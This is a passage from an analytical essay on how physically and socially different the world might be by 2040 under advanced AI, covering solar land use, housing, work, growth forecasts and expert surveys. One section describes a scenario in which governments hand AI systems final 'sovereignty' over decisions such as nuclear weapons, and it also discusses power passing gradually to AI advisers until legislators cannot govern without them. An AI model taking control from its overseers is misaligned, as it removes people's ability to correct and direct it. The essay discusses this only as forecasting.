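For the United States, which generates about 4,400 terawatt-hours a year, this gives 44,000,000 / 97, or roughly 450,000 square kilometres. Britain is cloudier, and its panels average about 10% of their maximum output over a year. The British government assumes in its planning policy that a solar farm takes up two to four acres per megawatt.

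| Place | Electricity per year now | Solar land for ten times as much | Share of all land |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 31,000 TWh | 3.2 million km² | 2% |
| United States | 4,400 TWh | 450,000 km² | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 300 TWh | 28,000–55,000 km² | 11–23% |

The world figure is about the area of India, or just over a third of the Sahara. The American figure is somewhat larger than California and exceeds the area of all the country's towns and cities, which cover about 3% of its land. Rooftop panels could replace little of that land. In 2016 the National Renewable Energy Laboratory estimated that panels on every suitable American roof would generate about 1,400 terawatt-hours a year, which is 3% of the total needed.

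The United States has enough empty land to keep most of this out of sight. In 2024 the federal government's land agency made about 31 million acres in the western states available for solar applications. At the average yield of American solar farms, that area could supply nearly three times the country's present electricity. Britain has no comparable empty land, so it would have to cover a large part of its countryside with solar panels, build offshore wind farms and nuclear plants, or buy energy-intensive goods from sunnier countries, the way much of Europe already buys aluminium from Iceland.

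Electricity is a small part of the energy people use, so ten times today's electricity would average only 35 terawatts, about twice what the world now gets from all fuels. The energy test for a transformed 2040 requires five times today's energy use per person. Reaching that level with ordinary solar farms would take about 8 million square kilometres, nearly the size of Brazil. Binder's plastic film, if it works, would need a little over a quarter of that area.

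Data centres would add to the demand. Sam Altman (2025), who runs OpenAI, wants to build "a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week". Each gigawatt would need about 90 square kilometres of solar panels to run day and night, before counting battery losses. After ten years at that pace, the panels would cover an area slightly larger than Denmark. That would transform parts of Nevada, but people in Leeds would still see the same view from their homes.

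### What people would keep

Americans have moved house less often as they have grown richer. According to the Census Bureau, about 20% moved each year around 1950, compared with roughly 8% now. This is a reason to doubt that greater wealth automatically makes people more eager to move. It doesn't prove that people have become more attached to their homes, because an ageing population and high house prices explain part of the fall.

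Cheap construction would not make a good location cheap either. In *No Price Like Home* (2017), Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger studied house prices in 14 rich countries and found that rising land prices account for about 80% of the increase since the Second World War. Robots can't add land in central Paris. They could build upwards, but existing owners often oppose tall buildings, and the law often supports them. England has about 380,000 entries on its list of protected buildings and around 10,000 conservation areas, where councils restrict changes to how streets look.

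Wealthy Londoners have already enlarged their houses within such rules by digging basements. Researchers at Newcastle University counted more than 4,600 basements that planners in seven London boroughs approved beneath houses between 2008 and 2017, some with cinemas and swimming pools. From the pavement, many of these houses look much as they did a century ago. Owners with robots could do the same in far more places, filling old houses with new machinery while leaving the exteriors unchanged.

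Japan replaces its houses much sooner than some other rich countries. According to Japan's land ministry, the average Japanese house is only about 32 years old when its owner demolishes it, compared with about 67 years in the United States and 81 in Britain. Japanese buyers have long preferred new homes, partly because earthquake standards keep improving. If robots made far better houses almost free, people in other countries could start replacing theirs sooner too. Even so, a rebuilt Japanese street usually keeps its old plots and layout, so returning residents can still find their way around.

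Travel could change a familiar place more than rebuilding would. In *The Future Mobility of the World Population* (2000), Andreas Schafer and David Victor found that people in very different societies spend a little over an hour a day travelling. As they get richer, they use faster vehicles and go farther in the same time. Only about 11% of the world's population took a flight in 2018, so air travel could grow a lot if everyone can afford to fly.

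Venice's historic centre had about 175,000 residents in 1951 and now has fewer than 50,000, while tens of millions of people visit the city each year. Someone from 1951 would still recognise the canals and palaces, but most of the schools, food shops and neighbours of that time have gone. Venice would easily pass the housing test, even though most people would say that daily life there has changed.

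### Work that people want a person to do

The loss of paid work would change people's routines even on a street where the buildings stayed the same. Rush hour would shrink, parents would be at home on weekday afternoons, and people would no longer have to get up for work. How much routines changed would depend partly on how many services people still wanted from other people.

The University of Chicago economist Alex Imas argues that as AI makes other things cheap, people will spend more on services in which the human provider is part of the product. Altman similarly writes that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care much about machines. He also expects the jobs of the far future to look fake to us, just as our office jobs would look fake to a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago.

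People seem to value a human provider when they want a relationship or a contest, and much less when they only want a task done. They still pay to watch human chess grandmasters, even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Lift passengers also once expected a human operator, but hardly anyone would pay for one now.

About a third of American payroll jobs are in health and social care, education, hotels, restaurants and entertainment. If only those jobs survived, paid work would fall to about a third of its present level, which is the cut-off for a transformed world. Many of these jobs would go too, because few customers care whether a person does work such as washing dishes. But people with time and money might want more teachers, carers and musicians than they can afford today.

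Time limits how far this could go. American adults now do about 22 hours of paid work a week on average, counting those who do none. To keep two-thirds of that work through one-to-one services alone, the average adult would have to buy nearly 15 hours of another person's time every week. Classes and concerts create far less work per hour of human company. An hour-long yoga class with 15 pupils takes four minutes of paid labour per pupil.

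Human services could therefore save many jobs, but probably not the normal working week unless governments or employers shared out the remaining work. *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* (Small, 2026) describes a similar proposal from Altman, which includes a national fund that pays citizens directly and trials of a four-day week at full pay. Working four days instead of five would keep 80% of today's hours, so a country where everyone did so would still count as familiar.

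### Four pictures of the 2030s

These changes could come in very different combinations. Four well-known descriptions show how much depends on which part of life the writer looks at.

| Picture | Homes and routines | Work | Government | Landscape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* | People love their families, play games and swim in lakes; a few connect their brains to computers | Whole classes of jobs disappear and people invent others | New policies add up gradually to a new social contract | Robots and data centres build more of themselves |
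| L Rudolf L, *A History of the Future* | Popular culture treats AIs as wise | Most capable organisations stop hiring technical staff around 2028 | People still set strategy but delegate more each year | Self-copying factories spread across Mars |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040: Plan A* | Anyone who wants a new robot-built flat can have one | 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37 | AI gains final control of nuclear weapons around 2040 | AI-run industry stays in special zones |
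| Kokotajlo's analogy | Horses and candles last for three years, then cars, electric light and smartphones arrive in two | People go from farms to factories to desks | Kings fall and an empire comes and goes | Cities and railways spread across the country |

Altman's essay is the gentlest of the four, but even he writes that the 2030s are likely to be "wildly different" in very important ways. His examples of what will stay the same, such as families and lakes, don't contradict that, because people could still swim in the same lakes after an industrial explosion. He imagines companies making the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots then running the whole supply chain to build more. If annual shipments grow steadily to half a million in 2030, as Smart Analytics Global expects, companies will make their millionth humanoid robot that year, but nobody knows whether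 those robots could run a mine.

Altman also has a business to defend, and the newsletter Faster, Please! calls him "hardly a disinterested observer" in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi complains that Altman's essay tries to persuade readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. That criticism is about whether people survive and stay in control, which matters more than whether daily life stays familiar.

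L Rudolf L's scenario shows how rapid AI progress can become hard to notice. From about 2028, AI systems do research at unprecedented speed, but they still need expensive experiments, and a lack of intelligence no longer limits much of ordinary life. GDP grows only 5% a year at a stage when AIs are still no better than people at long projects with no clear measure of success. The most dramatic growth is on Mars, where factories are on course to cover the planet by 2055. If their area doubled every year until then, they would cover about 4,400 square kilometres in 2040, less than three times the area of London, and an observer on Earth could miss them.

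Kokotajlo's analogy from February 2026 is about how change feels. Twyman reproduces it at length in *The Approach of the 2030s*. Someone in England lives from 1520 to 2020 at a hundredth of normal speed, so each century passes in a year. During the first two years, the state changes its religion several times and Parliament executes a king, but people still travel on horseback and read by candlelight. The third year is the last in which the narrator feels at home. Railways, telephones and aeroplanes arrive in the fourth, and by the end of the fifth a child has to explain how to use a smartphone.

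Kokotajlo suspects that this understates what AI would do, because AIs would multiply faster than people did and also become faster and smarter. But in the analogy, builders speed up along with thinkers. London's first underground railway took about three years to build, which the narrator would experience as eleven days. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could plan the tunnel in that time, but it couldn't make the concrete set faster. The analogy is more useful for showing that politics and beliefs can change completely while a town looks much the same.

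In the July interview, Kokotajlo was more cautious about social change. He said it would be much slower than the speed of AI suggests, because people would still think at their normal pace. AI advisers would speed them up somewhat, so he expected society to change at a pace between the two. People would find such a society bewildering, even if it looked bound by tradition to the AIs.

### Why *Plan A* is not a forecast

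Alexander explains that *Plan A* has America make only good decisions, while every other country behaves realistically. The *Plan A* team puts the chance of this plan or something like it at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. His median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the team's view that people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it. The 2040 date is therefore a target, and the team thinks superintelligence is more likely to arrive much earlier.

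The plan does contain conditional forecasts. In them, AI stops improving in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts, and governments limit growth to one doubling a year. The economy still grows by about 85% a year, so the summary's phrase "growth roughly doubling every year" means that the economy, not its growth rate, nearly doubles each year. AI Futures Project calculates that world GDP rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. (The footnote reads "200x orders of magnitude", presumably by mistake.)

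The LessWrong reviewer, who largely endorses the plan, thinks these growth rates are too high and expects 30% to 60% a year, even though real governments would probably impose weaker limits. Over the seven years from 2033 to 2039, that would multiply output by 6 to 27, compared with about 74 at the scenario's 85% a year. All of these figures depend on AI and robots being able to do nearly all the work by then, an assumption that Jones and Tonetti reject in their slower models.

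The scenario's payments to citizens are even harder to interpret. They rise 64-fold, from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, while an economy growing at 85% a year would grow less than fourfold in those two years. Governments tie the payment to the supply of computing power, and Alexander says the amounts are adjusted for extreme deflation. The increase can't simply measure how much more a family could buy.

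The share of people in work is a clearer guide to daily life. About 48% of all Americans have jobs today, so a fall to 8% would leave one worker for every six now. About a third of today's workers are in care, teaching and hospitality, well above the sixth who would remain. In this scenario, people would therefore do without most human-provided services, accept machines instead, or look after one another without pay.

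### Old institutions with new decision-makers

In *Plan A*, presidents and party leaders still run their countries from day to day in 2040. But once researchers are very confident that AI systems share human goals, governments hand those systems what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer", while people keep the "policy layer". If a president attempted a coup or ordered a nuclear strike for no reason, an AI would refuse to carry it out. The White House could look the same after the handover as it did before.

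That transfer would at least be public. A gradual one could happen without any vote, because following good advice doesn't require a law. In the scenario's early 2030s, voters and politicians already rely on AI forecasters to predict which policies will work. L Rudolf L describes governments whose human leaders make real strategic choices but depend on AI for nearly all the thinking behind them.

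Institutions have often kept their names and buildings after losing their power. Shoguns governed Japan for most of the time between 1192 and 1868, while emperors still reigned in Kyoto. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill since Queen Anne in 1708, but a clerk still announces the royal assent in Norman French. Walter Bagehot, in *The English Constitution* (1867), called the monarchy a "dignified" part of the state, which earned the public's loyalty, and the cabinet an "efficient" part, which governed.

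These cases make it quite plausible that parliaments would still meet in 2040 after most decisions had passed to AI. They are much weaker evidence of how quickly that transfer could happen. The British crown lost its power over generations, to politicians who fought for it. Officials could start to rely on a superintelligence within a few years if its advice kept proving better than their own judgment, though many would resist giving up their jobs.

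Counting how often legislators change AI drafts would not fully show who was in charge. A minister may sign every letter her staff write because they know exactly what she wants, and a parliament could approve every AI draft because the AI had learned what its members would accept. The real test would be whether members could act against the AI's advice. If they rejected its budget and nobody in parliament could write another, they would be unable to govern despite still having the right to.

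## What do forecasters expect by 2040, and what drives their disagreement?

Few forecasters have tried to predict how a parliament or a street will change by 2040. Most predict when AI will reach a given level of ability, and their dates depend heavily on the level they choose.

### When AI might arrive

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 on when machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was a 50% chance by about 2040 to 2050, with superintelligence following in less than 30 years.

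AI has improved greatly since then, but surveys of researchers still give similar dates. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A year earlier, the date had been 2060. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which compares several forecasting methods, reports that the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s.

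Small changes in wording can move these dates by decades. When Grace's team asked some of the researchers about every occupation instead of every task, the combined forecast was 2116. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap is a good reason not to put much weight on either date.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer project, LEAP, in which 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations make new forecasts every month. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in past forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public. For a survey in April and May 2026, the organisers defined AGI strictly, as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times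 the cost of human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they did agree, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. So for the typical expert, if the world of 2040 looks familiar, the most likely reason is that AGI has not arrived by then.

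Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two questions about AGI. In the easier one, a single system must pass several tests on a computer, including an old video game. The harder one includes a robotics test in which the system must assemble a complicated model car.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
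| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The easier AGI question | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The harder AGI question | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | AI fully automates AI research | End of 2028 |

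Some of these forecasts are compatible, since a system could assemble the model car in 2032 and still be worse than the best lawyers and managers in 2045. None of the dates is for superintelligence. It could follow AGI within months if AI automates its own research, or take decades, as experts expected in 2012 and 2013.

Profession explains little of the disagreement. *Introducing LEAP* compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, not many more than chance would produce. Individual experts differ much more. The top quarter gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while the bottom quarter gave at most 30%.

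### How much AI might change

LEAP's broadest question about 2040 uses the statistician Nate Silver's scale of technological importance, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. In spring 2026, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10. That is about a one-in-three chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture, even though the median expert gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by then. Part of the difference arises because a few very high answers can raise an average without moving a median.

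A technology can be as important as agriculture without changing how a town looks within 14 years, so these answers are little evidence about streets or power stations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) has the best evidence of how economists think capable robots would affect growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. In the fastest of their three scenarios for 2030, AI manages companies as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots in this scenario do housework faster and more reliably than people and perform every task in autonomous factories.

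On average, economists gave this scenario a 14% chance of being the closest match to 2030. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year if it happened, and by 2.5% without that assumption. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 was 1% to 7%. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050. If hours fell in proportion, the country would still easily pass the working-hours test for a materially similar world.

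Many of the reasons economists wrote down resemble the case for slow physical change. They mentioned the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, the supply of energy and chips, and the years it takes to build power plants and robotic factories. Some also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. That is weak evidence here, because no developed economy has had factories that run without workers. Construction times are a better reason to expect growth to start late than to expect it to be slow for twenty years afterwards. But some economists may have expected measured GDP to grow slowly even as factories multiplied.

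In a LEAP survey from June and July 2026, the median expert expected somewhat faster growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives a median of 5% for advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. Set beside the models of automated growth, these forecasts are far apart:

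| Forecast or model | Main assumption | Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median economist, United States | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 3.5% | 20 years | 1.4 times |
| Median LEAP expert, advanced economies | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 5% | 14 years | 1.6 times |
| Jones, fast path in 2040 | All machines improve like computers | 13% | 5.7 years | 3.4 times |
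| Binder, emergency use | Full automation, with consumption | 38% | 2.2 years | 25 times |
| AI Futures Project, *Plan A* | Near-full automation under a treaty | 85% | 1.1 years | 470 times |

Binder's figure is for physical production and the others are for GDP or income, so the table slightly overstates the disagreement. Even so, economists who imagine factories full of capable robots expect output to take about nine times as long to double as Binder does, and agreeing on when AI will arrive would not resolve that difference.

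Scenario questions are also easy to misread. The institute originally reported that LEAP experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked them what share of the panel would later choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to actual progress. It corrected the report after readers pointed this out. An expert who was certain that the share would be 23% would give the rapid scenario almost no chance of being the panel's top choice. Even the slowest scenario had robots loading dishwashers in some homes, so an expert who expected less had no suitable option.

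LEAP's organisers asked experts and the public what percentage of American ride-hailing trips would be in vehicles of "SAE Level 4 or above", meaning cars that need no human driver within the area where they operate. The share was 0.27% in late 2024. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027 and 20% in 2030, while the public's median forecast for 2030 was 12%.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the project, explains his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He assumed that the share would double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The experts' forecast for 2027 would require it to triple every year. Mayland compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies still have to expand city by city and deal with one set of rules after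 another. Waymo's rides roughly doubled in the year to February 2026, so his forecast for 2027 looks better so far. The two forecasts for 2030 are close, and either would leave most American road traffic as it is.

LEAP's median expert also expects AI to use 7% of American electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040. These shares are compatible with total electricity use staying about the same or growing tenfold.

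Forecasts for the other physical tests are much harder to find. The institute has surveyed its panel about robotics, but none of the medians above covers how many homes will be new or how much energy each person will use in 2040 if superintelligence arrives in 2030. Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* forecasts employment in one kind of manual job, but only to 2035. One of its professional forecasters points out that replacing seven million such workers would take a lot of robots. Most physical forecasts for 2040 come from models and scenarios whose authors chose the assumptions themselves.

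### What AI companies' spending implies

Companies also reveal what they expect when they decide how much to invest. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter put the total at $755 billion for 2026, based mostly on the companies' forecasts, and estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

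They ask how much more productive AI would have to become for this spending to break even. In their simplest model, AI's productivity suddenly rises by a factor m, and companies respond by increasing their stock of equipment by the same factor. A quarter of the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If spending in 2022 only replaced old equipment, the original stock K was worth 155/0.25, or $620 billion. Spending over the four years from 2024 to 2027 is then:

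total spending = K × (m − 1 + 0.25) + 3 × 0.25 × m × K

The first part pays for the expansion and one year of replacement, and the rest pays for three more years of replacement at the new size. Actual and projected spending totals $2,452 billion, which gives an m of about 2.7.

Wachter and Wachter then suppose a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and a 50% chance of another in 2030. They chose 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, so the probabilities below are also assumptions.

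| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Extra GDP from AI by 2030 | AI's share of output | Power for AI equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | 141 GW |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | 380 GW |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | 1,020 GW |

The last row would be a visible physical change. It would take about 80% as much power as all large American power plants can now produce, although not all the data centres would be in the United States. This estimate is based on a cost of $12.5 billion per gigawatt of AI equipment. Wachter and Wachter also cite an estimate of up to $40 billion, which would cut the power figures by more than two-thirds.

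This is good evidence that managers expect AI to be very valuable, but they could be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed at the time. Each company may also be investing as if it will win most of the same market. In the slides for their paper, Wachter and Wachter write that the boom has appeared in investment data but "not yet in productivity data". If it never appears in productivity data, they would call the spending the largest misallocation of capital in history.

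Their GDP figures may also be too high even if AI improves as much as managers expect, because the model adds AI's output to everything else at fixed prices. If people can't easily use AI services in place of housing or care, the price of AI services would fall as they became abundant, and by the weak-link argument GDP would rise less than the model shows.

Productivity in the rest of the economy doesn't improve in this model, so no robots or automated factories build more of themselves. The paper's abstract gives expected long-term growth of about 7% a year, but the slides show that this figure is for the AI sector alone. Even after two further jumps, GDP in 2050 is on average only about three times what it would be without the boom. The spending is therefore much stronger evidence for forecasts of early and powerful AI than for a physical economy that doubles every year.

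### How past forecasts turned out

The history of solar power is a reason to doubt that change will be slow. In 2009 the world had about 23 GW of solar panels, and the International Energy Agency projected 244 GW by 2030. Capacity passed that level in 2016 and exceeded 2,000 GW by the end of 2024. It had doubled about every 2.3 years for 15 years, without superintelligence. The agency based its projections on existing policies and did not present them as its best guesses, but it also repeatedly assumed that yearly construction would grow little, if at all.

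Forecasters badly underestimated how fast solar power would grow, but it still supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024. Those who expected most power stations to remain in use were right.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about driverless cars. In 2017 the research group RethinkX predicted that shared driverless cars would cut the number of passenger vehicles in the United States from 247 million in 2020 to 44 million in 2030 (Electric Cars Report, 2017). The country now has 289 million cars and light trucks. To reach 44 million by the end of 2030, Americans would have to scrap vehicles at more than four times the current rate and stop buying new ones.

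One forecast for self-driving cars was far too high. According to METRO Magazine, the Boston Consulting Group estimated that shared self-driving electric cars could cover 800 to 925 billion miles a year in the United States by 2030, and it called this estimate conservative. The lower figure is more than 6,000 times the total distance that Waymo's driverless cars had covered by September 2025. In 2025 there were about 8,000 driverless taxis in around 20 cities worldwide, according to the IEA's *Autonomous vehicles*.

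Forecasters have since become more careful. In 2023, S&P Global Mobility's *Autonomous vehicle reality check* acknowledged that earlier expectations had not come true and expected no widespread use of autonomous vehicles for another decade. Analysts cited in Goldman Sachs' *Partially autonomous cars forecast to comprise 10 percent of new vehicle sales* expected cars that let drivers look away from the road in some conditions to make up 10% of global sales in 2030, down from their earlier forecast of about 12%. They expected fully driverless cars to make up about 2.5% of sales.

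Forecasts for driverless taxis could now be too cautious. The World Economic Forum (2025) expects large numbers of them in 40 to 80 cities by 2035. The world's fleet more than doubled in 2025, and if it doubled every year until 2035, it would exceed eight million, or more than 100,000 per city if spread across 80 cities.

For AI itself, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated scores on difficult tests. In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best score by June 2022 on MATH, a collection of school competition problems. They predicted 12.7%, and the best system reached 50.3%. LEAP's first surveys in 2025 included a question on FrontierMath, whose problems can take a doctoral student several days. Only 23% of experts expected AI to master it by the end of 2030. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set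 of the hardest problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

The same thing nearly happened while a LEAP survey was still open. In spring 2026, experts forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time it takes a skilled person. When the survey opened, the best model could handle 1.5-hour tasks, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that reached 3.1 hours.

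Factories make millions of nearly identical solar panels, and AI developers can test a new model within hours, so both technologies can improve through rapid repetition with little risk to bystanders. Driverless cars are harder to improve this way because they can kill people, and each new city has different streets and often different rules. Making robots or panels in a fenced-off industrial zone would probably be more like solar power, while rebuilding an occupied street would be more like introducing driverless cars. These are only three cases, however, and all are famous partly because the forecasts were so wrong.

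### Why high test scores have changed so little

Forecasters have badly underestimated AI's abilities, but its effects so far have mostly been smaller than its test scores would suggest. A critic whom AI Futures Project paid to review *AI 2040* imagines showing today's scores to someone from 10 or 20 years ago and asking what the world must be like. That person would probably imagine AI with great political power, a string of far-reaching scientific discoveries, or at least mass unemployment among office workers.

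The critic suggests several reasons why none of this had happened by the summer of 2026. AI may rely more on memory than people do, so its scores exaggerate how well it would handle unfamiliar work. Weak links may hold back the rest of the economy. Or intelligence may not lead to progress as reliably as people assume. Psychology, for example, has attracted many brilliant researchers, but other scientists could not reproduce a large share of its results. On this view, anyone forecasting a sudden take-off has to explain why the gap between AI's scores and its effects will not persist over the next decade.

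Defenders of faster forecasts reply that people would have predicted the present quite well from a better measure than exams. Someone told that AI could reliably do three-hour programming tasks would have expected programmers to pay a great deal for it, and they do. One defender puts AI companies' revenue from coding at about $100 billion but gives no source. Defenders say people would have overestimated what a high exam mark meant because exams were easier to pass than they looked. The critic's supporters answer that the systems passing those exams are broad by the standards of ten years ago. If these systems have left most of the world unchanged, they argue, even broader ones might too.

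Kokotajlo also objects that AI companies use their own models to speed up AI research, which may be AI's most important real-world effect. He admits that his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, exaggerated AI's power to persuade people. But he says AI companies' revenue has grown faster than his team predicted in *AI 2027*, and that AI has added more to GDP growth than either scenario suggested.

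These replies are convincing about software. They show that AI has large effects once it can do whole tasks reliably, and faster AI research could bring superintelligence sooner. But programming and AI research both happen on computers, so faster progress in them doesn't show that building a factory or rewiring a house will speed up soon. The critic's claim about scientific discovery has also become harder to defend. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, though it warned that some could contain errors (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*).

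### Combining arrival, delay and growth

Three numbers account for most of the disagreement over physical output in 2040. They are the year in which superintelligence arrives (T), the start-up delay in years (L), and the doubling time after that (D). By the start of 2040, physical output would be multiplied by:

2^((2040 − T − L)/D)

If T + L is 2040 or later, the answer is 1, because automated growth has not begun.

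| Arrival and delay | D = 1 year | D = 2 years | D = 5 years | D = 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, 2-year delay | 256 | 16 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 2030, 5-year delay | 32 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 2035, 2-year delay | 8 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2035, 5-year delay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The date superintelligence arrives matters much more to forecasters who expect fast growth afterward. If output doubles every year, superintelligence arriving one year earlier doubles output in 2040. If output takes ten years to double, the same change adds only 7%. A new estimate of when AI will automate research can therefore greatly change a fast-growth forecast for 2040 while barely affecting a slow-growth one, which helps explain why the two camps find each other's debates so frustrating.

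The formula also gives deadlines for the energy test. A fivefold increase takes 2.3 doublings. If energy use per person grew in line with output, full-speed growth would have to begin by late 2037 if output doubled every year, by mid-2035 if it doubled every two years, and in 2028 if it doubled every five years.

The formula leaves out ordinary growth, which at 3% a year would raise output by about half between 2026 and 2040. It also assumes a constant doubling time, but growth might speed up as robots improve, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, or slow down when land runs short or voters object. Finally, it measures only total output, which could all come from a remote desert.

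A more serious problem is that the formula has the whole economy start doubling as soon as the delay ends, when in practice the automated sector would start small. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2030, the delay is three years, and automated industry then grows at a continuous rate of 60% a year. The formula multiplies output by 67 by 2040. In Binder's simple model of the transition, where the automated sector starts with nothing and receives investment worth 13% of GDP each year, total output would be only about six times as large. The formula gives a similar answer if the delay is about seven years. The three years needed to build the first factories are therefore too short a delay for the formula, unless the automated sector is already large by then.

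When the three numbers are uncertain, using the average of each can also give a misleading forecast. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2030, the delay is five years, and the doubling time is equally likely to be one year or five. By 2040, output would be multiplied by 32 or by 2, an average of 17. Using the average doubling time of three years gives only 3.2. The numbers probably also depend on one another. A superintelligence that was good at engineering could shorten both the delay and the doubling time, while a sudden arrival could frighten governments into lengthening them.

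### Forecasts that are too cautious or too bold

When forecasts are too cautious, the most common reason is that they apply growth rates from economies that depend on human labour to an economy that no longer does. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot-vacuum company iRobot, argues that every technology that reshaped the world economy needed more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use. His argument is a useful warning about how long new inventions take to spread, but electric motors took less than 40 years to provide half the mechanical power in American factories, even though people had to build the motors and reorganise every factory. If superintelligence arrived in 2030 and took five years to affect growth, growth of 3.5% a year would raise output by only 19% between 2035 and 2040, while doubling every two years would raise it almost sixfold. Anyone who assumes the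 lower rate has to explain what would slow production once it no longer needs workers.

Forecasters can also be too cautious if they treat a low forecast for GDP as a low forecast for physical output, or if they consider only the most likely outcome. For example, the median LEAP expert expects 5% growth in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, but also sees a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%.

Bold forecasters most often leave out the start-up delay. If output doubles every year, leaving out a three-year delay makes the forecast for 2040 eight times too high, and if output doubles every six months, it makes the forecast 64 times too high. Assuming that superintelligence arrives at the same time as AGI also makes the forecast too high if several years separate them.

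The other common mistake among forecasters who expect fast change is to assume full automation without saying so. Binder states this assumption, but people who repeat his doubling times often don't. Production could stall within a few years if even a few essential tasks still needed people. A forecaster who gives full automation by 2035 a 30% chance can't give a 32-fold rise in output by 2040 a higher chance, even if every other assumption in the model is right.
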